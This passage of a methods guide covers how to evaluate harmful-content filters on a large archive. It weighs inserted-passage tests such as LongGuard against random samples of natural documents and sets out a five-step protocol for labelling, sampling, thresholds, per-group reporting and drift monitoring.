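### Inserted passages and natural documents

Inserted-passage tests like LongGuard avoid the shortage of harmful examples. LongGuard has 17,600 inputs with an unsafe passage, whereas a random sample of that many reports from the archive in the example would contain about 52 harmful ones. Researchers can also change only the length or the position of the passage, so they can tell what caused a miss. This is harder with natural documents, because long reports also differ from short ones in subject, age and style.

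A test that inserts harmful passages into documents can't measure precision or recall in a real collection, because the researchers decide how much harmful text there is and what it looks like. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are synthetic and say that future datasets should come from naturally occurring interactions. For an archive, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because an inserted chat request is probably easier to find than harm written in a report's own style.

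A random sample of natural documents has the right mix of subjects, quotations and harm. A test set made from past flags or complaints leaves out the harm that nobody noticed, so it will make recall look too high. Similarly, Microsoft advises customers of its Azure AI Content Safety service to confirm a suspected error, then try different severity thresholds, word lists or custom categories. This may fix the errors that people find, but it gives no way to estimate how many they haven't found.

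An archive can combine the two kinds of test. When random sampling turns up a harmful report that the filter missed, staff can run the filter again on just the page with the harmful passage. If the filter flags the page, the report's length probably caused the miss. If it misses the page too, the wording is the more likely cause, and splitting reports into chunks won't help. Staff can also insert the passage at different positions in other reports of the same type, and have raters read each one to check that the passage is still harmful there.

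### A short protocol

1. **Agree on the labels.** Write the labelling rule and have two raters try it on about 100 documents, including some that are probably harmful. Revise the rule until they mostly agree on both harm and quotation.
2. **Draw the sample.** Sort the collection by document type, length and period, and take random documents from every score band in each group. Three types, three lengths and three periods make 27 combinations, which would leave only 37 of 1,000 labels for each. It is more realistic to report results by type, then by length, then by period.
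3. **Reset the threshold.** Split the labelled documents at random into two halves. Choose the threshold on one half, giving each document the weight of all those it represents, and measure the results on the other. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would catch about 176 more harmful reports and add about 3,800 false alarms. If the filter works on chunks, apply the threshold to the document's combined score, since false alarms add up over a long document.
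4. **Report the results for each group.** Give recall and the false positive rate with 95% intervals, and state how many harmful documents each recall figure is based on. An average can hide a failure on long texts. On one task, Ronchetti measured an AUROC of 0.853 for medium-length inputs and 0.607 for those over 1,000 tokens. For calibration, use a few broad score bands and compare the average score in each with the share of documents that are harmful. Talwar notes that ECE, as formally defined, can't be estimated from samples.
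5. **Check for drift.** Keep a few hundred documents fixed and rescore them every month. If their scores change, the filter has changed, as Perspective did when Jigsaw retrained it without notice. For newly added documents, compare the scores and the share flagged with earlier months. Label a fresh random sample once or twice a year even if these look stable, because a filter can flag the same share of documents while missing more of the harmful ones.
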